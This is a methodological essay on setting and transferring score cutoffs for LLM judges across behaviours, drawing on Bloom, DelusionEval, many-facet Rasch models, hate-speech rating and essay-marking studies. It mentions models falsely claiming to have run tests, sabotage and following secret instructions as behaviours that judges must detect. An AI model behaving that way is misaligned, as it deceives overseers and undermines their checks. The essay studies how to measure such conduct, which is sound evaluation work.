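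The corrected figures are less precise than they look. Readers found only two cases at the bottom of the scale, and those two account for 32 of the estimated cases. If readers had found four, they would have accounted for 64. A team that suspects its judge of missing cases should therefore use more of its labels on low-scoring outputs, even though reading them is dull and mostly turns up no cases.

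### How exam boards use the same idea

Educational testers have long used human judgements about real candidates to set pass marks. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers sort pupils they know into those who have mastered the subject and those who haven't, without looking at the test scores. The testers then plot each group's scores and put the pass mark where the curves cross, or to one side if one kind of error is worse.

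The same method gives a deference cutoff of 5 in the first invented example. Non-cases outnumber cases 6 to 3 among responses that score 4, but cases outnumber non-cases 9 to 2 among those that score 5, so the curves cross between the two scores. For deception, the curves cross between 6 and 7, so the cutoff is 7.

The people labelling an AI's responses usually read the same text as the judge. If a model falsely reports that it ran some tests, and nothing in the transcript reveals this, the labellers and the judge may all mark the response as honest. Their agreement would then make the judge look more accurate than it is. For deception especially, labellers need evidence beyond the model's own words, such as a log of what it did.

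In the borderline-group method, the panel identifies candidates who are on the line between passing and failing, and the median score of those candidates becomes the pass mark. An evaluation team could do this by giving readers a third label, "borderline". If the deference replies labelled borderline had a median score of 5, the cutoff for deference would be 5.

This takes fewer labels, but it depends on readers using "borderline" to mean a middling amount of the behaviour. Many will also use it when they can't tell what is happening, and the cutoff will then be based on the most confusing transcripts. About half of the borderline responses pass by design, which may be too lenient for sabotage. The team also still needs clear cases and non-cases to measure the judge's errors.

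### How many labels it takes

The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a false-positive rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 non-cases. With 50 non-cases, the margin is about 8 points. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 true cases, and a sensitivity of 50% takes 384.

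The 50 cases and 50 non-cases in the deception and deference example therefore support some conclusions but not others. At a cutoff of 7, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96% for deception and from 37% to 63% for deference. These intervals don't overlap, so the team can be confident that the cutoff works less well for deference. When the team moves the deference cutoff to 5, the two behaviours' false-positive rates are 6% and 8%, but the intervals are roughly 2% to 16% and 3% to 19%, so the team can't claim that the rates match.

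Showing that a cutoff doesn't carry over usually takes fewer labels than showing that it does. To estimate the difference between two false-positive rates of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, a team would need about 277 non-cases for each behaviour. Finding no significant difference with only 50 labels is therefore weak evidence that the cutoff carries over.

When a behaviour is rare, it is hard to collect enough true cases. If it appears in 2% of responses, a random sample needs about 6,900 responses to contain 138 cases. The team can instead sample more heavily from high-scoring responses and reweight the results, or instruct a model to misbehave and use its responses. Instructed misbehaviour may be more blatant than natural misbehaviour, which would make the judge's sensitivity look too high.

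The formula also assumes that responses are independent. Five transcripts from one scenario provide less information than five from different scenarios. If a team tries six cutoffs and picks the one with the best results, those results will somewhat overstate how accurate the cutoff is. The team should use one set of labels to choose the cutoff and another to calculate the error rates it reports.

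### Bloom's single cutoff

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, uses a cutoff of 7 for all four of its benchmark behaviours. Gupta and colleagues tested it in two ways, but neither gives error rates for each behaviour.

They began with ten artificial quirks, such as self-promotion or forming emotional bonds with users. For each quirk, they instructed one copy of a model to show it and gave another copy no such instruction. They then generated 50 transcripts from each copy, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the share of each copy's transcripts that scored 7 or above. The instructed copy's share was clearly higher for every quirk except self-promotion. When the researchers read the self-promotion transcripts, they found that the uninstructed copy did promote itself about as often as the instructed one.

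This resembles the contrasting-groups method, but the groups are based on the models' instructions rather than on human readings of the responses. A model told to promote itself may sometimes fail to, and an ordinary model may do it unprompted. The test therefore shows that the scores respond to the behaviour, but not how often the judge is right about individual transcripts. It also gives little help in choosing a cutoff. If an instructed model mostly scores 9 and an ordinary one mostly scores 2, any cutoff from 3 to 9 will separate them.

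The other test did use human labels. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in the benchmarks, had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues note that they probably had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's prompts by looking at the two models' mistakes.

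Gupta and colleagues argue that a judge doesn't have to match people across the whole scale if its scores will only be turned into a yes or a no, and that agreement at the extremes matters more. When they grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), Opus and the human labels agreed most often in the low and high groups. They found no pattern in the few cases where one score was low and the other high. Some of those transcripts were very technical, and others contained borderline behaviour that could be read in different ways.

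The argument is sound for responses far from the cutoff. A judge that confuses a 9 with a 10 will fail the response either way. But a cutoff of 7 is the lowest score in the high group, so confusing a 6 with a 7 changes the result. How much this matters depends on how many responses fall in the middle of the scale. That number probably differs between behaviours, because an agent usually either carries out a secret instruction or doesn't, while deference varies by degree.

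Bloom's data suggest that scores in the middle of the range deserve attention. When the researchers ran the same scenarios five times, those with very high or very low average scores gave steady results, while those with middling averages varied a lot because small differences in the conversation could change how the model behaved. A behaviour with many such scenarios will have many responses near the cutoff, where there is the least evidence that the judge agrees with people.

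Forty transcripts across 12 behaviours is only about three per behaviour. Three transcripts can expose a gross failure, such as a judge that gives obvious sabotage a 2, but they are weak evidence that a judge works. Even if all three are true cases, a judge that catches only half of such cases will still catch all three one time in eight. The three transcripts also have to include both cases and non-cases, so there may be just one of either.

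Pooling the behaviours doesn't fix this. If the judge scored sabotage two points too low, only about three of the 40 transcripts would be affected, and the overall correlation might hardly change. The correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that Opus 4.1 broadly ranks transcripts as people do, but it doesn't show that 7 is the right cutoff for delusional sycophancy or for sabotage.

Gupta and colleagues say that trust in Bloom's results depends heavily on checking the judge on the behaviour being measured. They found that Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preferential bias in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation, although the absolute figures differed. The matching order is reassuring for comparing models, but a gate that blocks any model above 20% needs the absolute figure to be right.

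### Different cutoffs for different behaviours

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash score them for 28 behaviours, which they call codes. Some codes apply to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient, and others to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts.

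The judge's prompt defines a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means the behaviour is clearly absent, 5 means the case is borderline or ambiguous, and 10 means the behaviour is strongly and unambiguously present. Moore and colleagues treated the score as a rough measure of the judge's confidence, so they expected a higher cutoff to give fewer mistaken flags and more misses. They set the cutoff at 7 for 16 of the codes. For the other 12, including all those related to self-harm and violence, they used 9 to minimise mistaken flags.

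To check the judge, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 10 that the judge had flagged and 10 chosen at random, for a total of 560. Three people labelled each message without knowing the judge's answer, and the majority decided. The labellers had all co-written the paper, so the labels reflect the team's understanding of the codes.

The judge agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

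κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives a yes label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.566. A similar statistic for agreement among the human labellers was 0.613, so the judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.

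That result obscures how often the judge flagged messages wrongly. Precision, the share of flags that people confirm, was 0.612 on all 560 messages but only 0.388 on the 280 random ones. The random messages are a better guide to an observed rate, because the other 280 were picked because they had been flagged. People found the relevant behaviour in 25 of the random messages, while the judge flagged 49. If those messages are typical, the judge roughly doubled the apparent rate of the behaviours, averaged over the codes.

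The results for individual codes are more useful for choosing cutoffs, although each is based on only 20 messages. In this selection from the paper's results, the last column is the kappa for agreement among the human labellers.

| What the chatbot does | Cutoff | Flags that people confirmed | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | 7 | 13 of 14 | 0.79 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 7 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
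| Misrepresents its abilities | 7 | 5 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 7 | 4 of 13 | 0.17 |
| Discourages self-harm | 9 | 7 of 10 | 0.93 |
| Facilitates self-harm | 9 | 3 of 10 | 0.48 |
| Facilitates violence | 9 | 3 of 10 | 0.88 |

At the same cutoff of 7, people confirmed nearly all of the judge's flags for claims of sentience but fewer than a third of its flags for grand significance. Although the samples are small, the 95% intervals don't overlap (about 69% to 99% for sentience and 13% to 58% for grand significance). The same cutoff therefore gives different precision for the two behaviours.

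The last column helps explain why. For grand significance, the three readers never all agreed that a message showed the behaviour. The problem there seems to be the definition, which no cutoff can fix. For facilitating violence, the readers agreed closely with each other, but even with the cutoff at 9 they rejected 7 of the judge's 10 flags, which looks more like a fault in the judge.

The human labels aren't perfect either. When Moore and colleagues reviewed some of the disagreements, they sometimes sided with the judge. In one message, the chatbot told a user it could feel the user's feet on the earth. Two of the three readers said this didn't misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers thought it probably did.

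Two codes were checked more thoroughly because their topics were sensitive. Two researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags (85%) for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 (62%) for violent thoughts, although both codes had a cutoff of 9. In the 20-message test, people had confirmed 8 of 10 flags for each code. A small check can therefore miss a large difference between behaviours, even when the team checks every behaviour separately.

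### When the cutoffs change between papers

In August 2026, some of the same researchers turned the codes into a test for new chatbots, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The test replays real conversations from the chat logs up to one of the user's messages, and a new model writes the next reply. A judge then scores the reply. The test uses 677 conversation histories and 16 of the chatbot codes. The cutoff is 7 for eight codes, 9 for four codes, and 5 for the four harm codes.

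The four harm codes cover facilitating and discouraging self-harm and violence. The March paper lists a cutoff of 9 for all four, while *DelusionEval* uses 5. Moore and colleagues say the *DelusionEval* cutoffs were chosen in the original work to maximise precision, but they don't explain the change. The March paper's error counts for these codes are for a cutoff of 9, so they don't measure how well 5 works. Anyone who plans to reuse the harm codes should first ask the researchers or check the public code.

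The change could matter because the judge's instructions define a 5 as borderline or ambiguous, so a doubtful case counts with a cutoff of 5 but not with a cutoff of 9. *DelusionEval* includes a reply from a small Qwen model that got a 5 for claiming that other people admire the user. That code has a cutoff of 9, so the reply didn't count, but a 5 for facilitating violence would have.

A low cutoff is also strict for codes about facilitating harm but lenient for codes about discouraging it, because discouraging harm is a wanted behaviour. With a cutoff of 5, even a vague warning can count in a model's favour.

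The judge also changed between the papers. *DelusionEval* uses GPT-5.1, but the kappa of 0.566 it gives for the classifier comes from the Gemini model in the March study. An appendix compares the two judges on the 16 codes by applying the August cutoffs to messages that people had already labelled. Gemini had the higher kappa (0.562 against 0.509), while GPT-5.1 had slightly higher accuracy (79.8% against 77.9%).

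That combination implies GPT-5.1 flagged fewer messages. In the March test, people found the behaviour in about a third of the messages for these codes. If the share was the same here, GPT-5.1 flagged about a quarter of the messages and Gemini about half. The same cutoffs were a good deal stricter in practice with GPT-5.1, the new judge.

*DelusionEval* also averages codes with different cutoffs into categories. Its sycophancy category has two codes with a cutoff of 7 and three with a cutoff of 9. GPT-5.4's overall sycophancy rate of about 21% averages 62% for positive affirmation (cutoff 7), 30% for summarising what the user said (cutoff 9) and three much lower figures. The average doesn't show how much of the difference between codes comes from the behaviour and how much from the cutoff.

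Comparing two models within a category is safer than comparing categories, because both models face the same mix of cutoffs. If a model has a higher rate for sycophancy than for facilitating harm, the first rate was measured with a cutoff of 7 or 9 and the second with a cutoff of 5. Moore and colleagues recommend looking at the individual codes for a related reason. Codes within a category can move in opposite directions and cancel out.

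The page for the released dataset, Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), lists 725 conversation windows and 18 codes, more than the paper uses, but gives no cutoffs. The two extra codes are for validating a user's feelings about self-harm and violence. Users of the data can find cutoffs for the other 16 codes in the August paper but have to go back to the March paper for these two, which had a cutoff of 9 under a different judge.

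### Some traits are harder to agree on

The differences between codes fit evidence from a study of broader traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judge models rated the responses on five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The study compared each model's average rating from the judges with its average rating from people.

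| Trait | Correlation between people and judges | 95% interval | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Deference | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.59 | 0.31 |

People and judges agreed most on guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) and least on deference (here, staying within the request and withholding judgement). One possible reason is that people's ratings of deference weren't very consistent. The last column shows how well one half of the human ratings for each model matched the other half, and a low figure limits how well anything else can match them.

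But the ratings of verbosity were just as inconsistent, and the judges still reached a correlation of 0.53. So inconsistent ratings alone don't seem to explain the result for deference. The judges may have used different criteria for deference than the people did. With only 25 models, though, the intervals overlap heavily, and the gap between the traits could be partly chance.

These correlations don't establish a cutoff, because the study never converted the ratings into passes and fails. They compare averages over many responses, where individual errors partly cancel out. A cutoff is applied to one response at a time, and even the human raters agreed only modestly on single responses. A team will probably need more labels, and more work on the definition, to set a cutoff for deference than for guardedness.

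People and judges can also respond to different things even when their ratings correlate fairly well. Contreras found that the judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A verbosity cutoff based on those judges would be close to a word limit. The human raters seem to have meant something else by verbosity, so a long answer to a question that needed one could fail even though people wouldn't call it verbose.

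## Testing whether a judge uses the scale alike for every behaviour

Human labels can show that a cutoff of 7 catches 90% of deceptive responses but only half of deferential ones, as in the invented example in the last section. They don't show why. The deference criterion may be harder to meet, or the judge may be unusually strict about deference or space its scores differently. Replacing the judge may fix the problem if that judge is unusually strict, but not if the criterion is hard to meet under every judge.

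Educational testers have the same trouble with human examiners, and they separate the causes with a statistical model.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, treats a score as the result of several influences that add together. It gives the odds that a judge awards one score rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

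P_k is the probability of score k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next score down. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the response's standing, which is how much of the construct it shows.
- δ, the criterion's difficulty. A response with the same standing gets lower scores on a more difficult criterion.
- α, judge severity, which is how much of the behaviour this judge needs to see before it gives a high score.
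- τ_k, the category threshold for moving from score k−1 to score k.

All four terms are in logits, the unit of log odds. Suppose a judge can only flag a response or leave it alone, and the terms for one response add up to zero. The odds of a flag are then 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If the criterion were one logit harder, the odds would fall to e⁻¹, or about 0.37 to 1, and the chance of a flag would fall to 27%. If it were two logits harder, the chance would be 12%.

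The drop is steeper on a longer scale because the extra difficulty applies at every step. With four scores and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, one logit of extra difficulty lowers the chance of scoring 3 or 4 from 50% to 17%.

An extra logit of judge severity has the same effect on a score as an extra logit of difficulty, so an analyst can't tell from a single low score which of them caused it. Separating the two effects takes many scores, from several judges on several criteria. A severe judge gives low scores, which makes a target model look better on sycophancy, where lower is better.

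### Two tests of a shared cutoff

A cutoff can carry over from sycophancy to sabotage only if the judge spaces its scores the same way for both. The formula above assumes this, since it uses the same thresholds τ_k for every criterion. Psychometricians call this the rating scale model. The partial credit model instead gives each criterion i its own thresholds, τ_ik.

An invented example shows how much the spacing of the thresholds can matter. A judge scores from 1 to 4, with a cutoff of 3. Its thresholds are −1, 0 and 1 for sycophancy and −2, 1 and 1 for sabotage. Both sets average zero, so neither criterion is harder overall. But if θ, δ and α are all zero, a response has a 50% chance of reaching the cutoff for sycophancy and a 31% chance for sabotage. For sabotage, the judge more readily scores above 1 but then tends to stop at 2.

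To test whether behaviours share thresholds, the analyst fits the rating scale model and the partial credit model to the same scores and checks whether the partial credit model fits better by more than chance would explain. A ten-point scale has nine thresholds, of which eight can vary once their average is fixed. For four behaviours, the rating scale model therefore has 8 free thresholds and the partial credit model has 32. If the shared thresholds are correct, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the 24 extra parameters should exceed 36.4 only about 5% of the time. With tens of thousands of scores, even a trivial difference in thresholds will push the result above 36.4, so it helps to calculate how much the difference changes the chance of crossing the cutoff.

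The test also needs enough transcripts in each score category. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a Rasch study of survey items, uses a common minimum of ten observations per category. If a judge gives 95% of 1,000 sabotage transcripts a 1, only 50 are left for the other nine scores, an average of fewer than six each.

Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026), in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, examined whether prompts could share thresholds. Three older language models acted as judges, scoring speeches and other texts from 1 to 10 on many prompts about ethical persuasion. The researchers began with a partial credit model and found between one and six pairs of thresholds out of order for each prompt, meaning that a step up the scale was often easier than the step below it. They tried shorter scales and settled on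 four categories, merging 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 8–10. These categories worked in much the same way across prompts, so the researchers switched to the rating scale model.

That is encouraging for shared thresholds, but only on a coarser scale. After the merger, a cutoff of 7 is impossible because a 6 and a 7 are the same score. The researchers had also removed badly fitting prompts and texts, which makes the remaining prompts look more alike. They report no formal comparison of the two models.

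The other requirement is that a judge should be equally strict, relative to other judges, about every behaviour. The analyst tests this by adding an interaction term:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − μ_ij

Here μ_ij is the extra severity of judge j on behaviour i. If μ_ij is zero for every judge and behaviour, a judge that is half a logit stricter than the other judges on sycophancy is also half a logit stricter on sabotage, and the same correction works for both behaviours. If μ_ij is 1 for a judge on sabotage, that judge has a 27% chance of flagging a response that a typical judge has a 50% chance of flagging.

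This test needs several judges to score the same responses on every behaviour, as in the ratings Contreras collected. With only one judge, a team can't tell whether the judge is especially strict about sabotage or sabotage is a difficult criterion. Even with several judges, a bias they all share still ends up in the difficulty term. The judges and the target models are all language models and may have similar blind spots, so Contreras made human ratings the main criterion.

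### A harder criterion or a rarer behaviour?

Suppose the judges pass both tests, but the model's difficulty estimate is one logit higher for sabotage than for sycophancy. Sabotage may be rarer, in which case the low scores are correct. The gap therefore doesn't show that judges are stricter when scoring sabotage, or that the sabotage cutoff should be lowered.

The scores can't settle this. Add any number c to the standing of every sabotage response and to the difficulty of the sabotage criterion, and the model predicts exactly the same scores:

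(θ + c) − (δ + c) = θ − δ

*DRIVE-T* (2025), which applies these models to tests of how well people read charts, points out that the analyst has to constrain the parameters to get a unique solution. A common choice is to set an average to zero. This does little harm within one construct. If ten criteria all measure hatefulness, each comment has one level of hatefulness that applies to all ten, so a criterion with lower scores must be harder. Sycophancy and sabotage share no such level, so a single θ for both would average unrelated things.

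Anchors supply what is missing. Suppose people pick 100 responses that they consider just serious enough to fail for sycophancy and another 100 for sabotage. The analyst fixes the standing of both groups at the same value. If the judge flags 50 of the borderline sycophancy responses and 27 of the borderline sabotage responses, its flagging rule is about one logit harder to satisfy for sabotage. Rarity can't explain the gap, because people chose the responses and there are equally many of each. (These numbers are invented.)

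When people chose the anchor responses, they decided that the two borderlines were equally serious. The model only converts that decision to the judge's scale, so the anchors can't prove that it is correct.

Graded example responses are similar to anchors but take less work. For each behaviour, the team adds sample responses scored 3, 5 and 7 to the rubric, which may help the judge use the scale in the same way for every behaviour. How well this works depends on the choice of samples. The team also has to keep the samples separate from the anchors it uses for checking, because a judge that has already seen the right score for a response will look better calibrated than it is.

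Anchors can also show where two scales differ. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* describes "partial anchoring", which fixes the thresholds at their human values but estimates each item's difficulty from language models' answers. A team could do the same with a judge's scores. If the statistical model fits well with partial anchoring but not when the difficulties are also fixed at their human values, the judge spaces its scores as people do but is stricter than they are on some criteria.

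When behaviours are clearly distinct, the analyst needs a multidimensional model, which gives each response a separate standing for each behaviour and estimates how the standings correlate. A pattern in the residuals, the differences between the scores and the model's predictions, is a sign that a one-dimensional model is inadequate. For example, one standing per response isn't enough if the same responses score higher than predicted on all the sycophancy criteria and lower than predicted on the sabotage criteria. But the multidimensional model has a separate zero point for each behaviour, so the analyst still needs anchors to match a point on one dimension to a point on another.

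### Nine language models rate hate speech

The closest thing to a full run of these checks is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which studies hate speech rather than model behaviour. It used 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. For each comment, labellers answered ten questions, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The dataset's creators had used Rasch methods to design the questions as steps on a single scale from supportive to genocidal speech.

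Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. To place the models on the human scale, they fixed each comment's position and each question's difficulty at the values from the human ratings. Much of this analysis used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, which makes these fixed values unusually reliable.

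All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama, where lower severity means flagging more readily. Llama's odds of giving the next higher answer were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher severity (correlation 0.52), so a team that upgrades its judge may catch less with the same cutoff.

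One correction per judge would not be enough, because the differences between judges vary by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added an interaction term for each pairing of judge and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant at the lenient 10% level, where about nine would be significant by chance. A joint test gives strong evidence that the 90 terms are not all zero, with a chi-square of 499.6 on 90 degrees of freedom.

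The interactions showed that every model was more likely to label a comment hate speech than its overall severity would predict. The models were generally less likely than predicted to label comments dehumanising, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people labelled it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models labelled it violent, but 75% of people also labelled it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally. They also suspect that safety training has taught the models to apply the hate speech label to any negative language near a mention of a protected group.

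A judge can flag too readily on one criterion and too rarely on another, even when it uses the same scale in the same conversation. If the team lowered the cutoff for both hate speech and calls for genocide, the judge would catch more calls for genocide but produce even more mistaken flags for hate speech.

The thresholds varied between questions too. For sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, they rose in order, as they should. For insult and status, one step was out of order, and for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, there was no consistent order. Disordered thresholds usually mean some middle answers are hardly ever the most likely choice, so judges jump from one end of the scale to the other. A cutoff placed among those answers doesn't separate distinct amounts of the behaviour. Sachdeva and Boudol show the thresholds for each question but don't formally test shared thresholds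 against separate ones.

Checking whether judges agree with one another would have missed much of this, because judges that all make the same jump agree very well. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanisation. Agreement on genocide was only 0.55, the lowest of the ten. The question itself may be partly at fault, since the original researchers had cut it from five answers to two because the five didn't work for human raters.

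Most models also became more severe when Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions in the prompt so that genocide came first. The change was significant for four of the nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of giving a higher answer nearly in half. All nine models were more likely to flag comments targeting Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and they were generally less likely to flag comments targeting gay people.

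Hate speech ought to be an easier test for judges than a pair of behaviours such as sycophancy and sabotage. Its ten questions concern one construct, so each comment has a single position on the scale, and the judges read the same text for every question. The researchers also had a tested human scale for comparison. The judges still didn't treat the ten questions alike, so it is hard to assume that they will treat separate behaviours alike, where none of these advantages hold. This result doesn't show how large the differences would be, though. If safety training causes much of the interaction, behaviours that training has affected less might show a smaller one. No published study seems to have run both tests on a set of behaviours like Bloom's.

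### How far a judge's severity carries over

Essay marking gives more direct evidence of how severity affects a cutoff. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays, and 11 of the 12 also marked 1,400 essays by English-speaking pupils. Each judge marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which leaves less room to select favourable results.

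On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet the judges' correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing a judge by correlation would have seen hardly any difference between them. Two trained people marked each English essay, and their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the language models' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

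With a pass mark, a judge's offset leads to wrong decisions. Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 600 and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. For 56% of all the essays, it gave a fail where the human mark was a pass. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-marked essays to correct the judge's average, these wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The human marks came from practice websites that don't identify their markers, so some of those errors may be the markers' own.

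The most useful result for a team that wants to reuse a cutoff is that judges' severity changed with the task. Between the Brazilian and English essays, it shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks, and Sunkavalli flagged 5 of the 11 judges for it. The cause is unclear because the language, essay type and markers all changed. A cleaner comparison kept the Brazilian essays and changed only the rubric, from five separate marks to one overall mark. Severity still shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. If changing the rubric can shift severity this much when the essays and the broad construct stay the same, a correction worked out on a sycophancy rubric is a poor guide to a sabotage rubric.

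The judges' severity relative to human markers also varied along the scale. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A correction based on average severity can therefore be wrong at the cutoff.

New versions of a judge changed the marks as well. All five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance would explain:

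| Change of judge | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates shifted marks in opposite directions, so a team can't expect a developer's next model to continue the trend. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement between judge and humans unchanged, but agreement changed measurably in four of the five cases. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the small Opus shift took about 100 essays.

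If a team sets its cutoffs for two behaviours with different versions of a judge, part of the difference between the cutoffs may come from the change in judge.

### Some criteria produce more scatter

Correcting a judge's severity fixes its average score, but its individual scores can still be more erratic for one criterion than for another, much as Apollo's judges were less accurate on ignored instructions than on deletions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small, openly available language models scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

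Cong and colleagues fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the scores given by people and another to the scores given by AI models. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average distance between the scores and the fitted Rasch model's predictions. They called a case hard if this distance was above the median for its group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for language models |
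|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

A summary is consistent if the source article supports its claims, so a judge has to check facts to score it. Coherence depends more on how the whole summary reads. A cutoff that works well for coherence could produce many more errors on consistency, even after the team has matched the judge's average severity on both. Similarly, a judge might score flattery steadily from tone alone but struggle with deception, where it has to compare a model's claims with the record.

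The pattern held when Cong and colleagues compared only the seven larger models with the three expert human raters, with a gap of 26 percentage points on consistency. They also refitted their statistical model with a term for each rater's severity on each criterion. How hard a case was for people still correlated only weakly (0.28) with how hard it was for the language models, so uneven severity doesn't explain the mismatch.

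These results don't show whether a cutoff can carry over, because the model assumes much of what a team would need to test. It assigns each summary a single quality for all four criteria, and it makes the criteria share one set of thresholds, which are constrained to be in order. A well-written summary full of false claims breaks the first assumption. Judges might all correctly give it a 5 for coherence and a 1 for consistency, but both scores would be far from the model's prediction. Some of the apparent difficulty could therefore come from the single-quality assumption. A low figure isn't always a good sign either, because a judge that based its coherence score on its overall impression would match the model's predictions very closely.

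### When a judge doesn't tell traits apart

Psychologists call that tendency the halo effect and have studied it in human raters for more than a century. It is a particular problem here because it can make a shared cutoff look better than it is.

In an invented example, people label 100 responses for sycophancy and deception. The judge detects sycophancy perfectly but can't distinguish deception from sycophancy, so it gives each response the same score for both.

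| What people see | Responses | Flagged for sycophancy | Flagged for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sycophancy only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deception only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The sycophancy cutoff passes both tests because the judge measures sycophancy even when it is scoring deception. It catches 40 of the 50 true cases of deception (80% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 others (a 20% false-positive rate), which suggests that the cutoff carries over fairly well. The observed rate of deception is 50%, the same as the true rate. The judge's scores for the two behaviours are identical, so the thresholds are too, and if every judge on the panel works this way, the interaction is zero.

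The judge is wrong about deception in all 20 responses that show only one of the behaviours, so these are the responses that reveal the problem. A team should therefore collect plenty of responses like these, even if they are unusual in practice. If nearly all of its deceptive examples are also sycophantic, no statistic will distinguish a good deception judge from one that actually detects sycophancy.

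Another check is to edit one behaviour out of a response and leave the other in place. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges with small edits, some of which changed the meaning the judge was supposed to assess and some of which did not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should but only 0.319 for changing it when they should. They tended to notice when a claim had become broader but mostly missed it when a claim expressed stronger commitment. A judge like that can look dependable in repeated tests and still fail to respond to the behaviour.

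To measure halo in the essay judges, Sunkavalli took the five marks a judge gave each essay, subtracted the marks the Rasch model predicted, and correlated the differences. The correlation is positive if a judge who gives an unexpectedly high mark for one skill tends to do the same for the others. The average was 0.26 for the language models and 0.15 for trained human markers, but the human figure came from different essays marked with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the models mark the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, the humans showed more halo. On one set of essays, the typical model's correlation was 0.19 and the two human markers' were 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the typical model's was 0.37 and the humans' were 0.53 and 0.59.

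Sunkavalli considers the question open, which seems right. The same human markers had halo figures of 0.00 to 0.26 when the analysis included only humans and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges, so a halo figure means little outside the analysis that produced it. The essay marks also fitted the Rasch model suspiciously well, with less random variation than independent marks should show, so Sunkavalli used the model only as a description and checked the severity results against plain averages.

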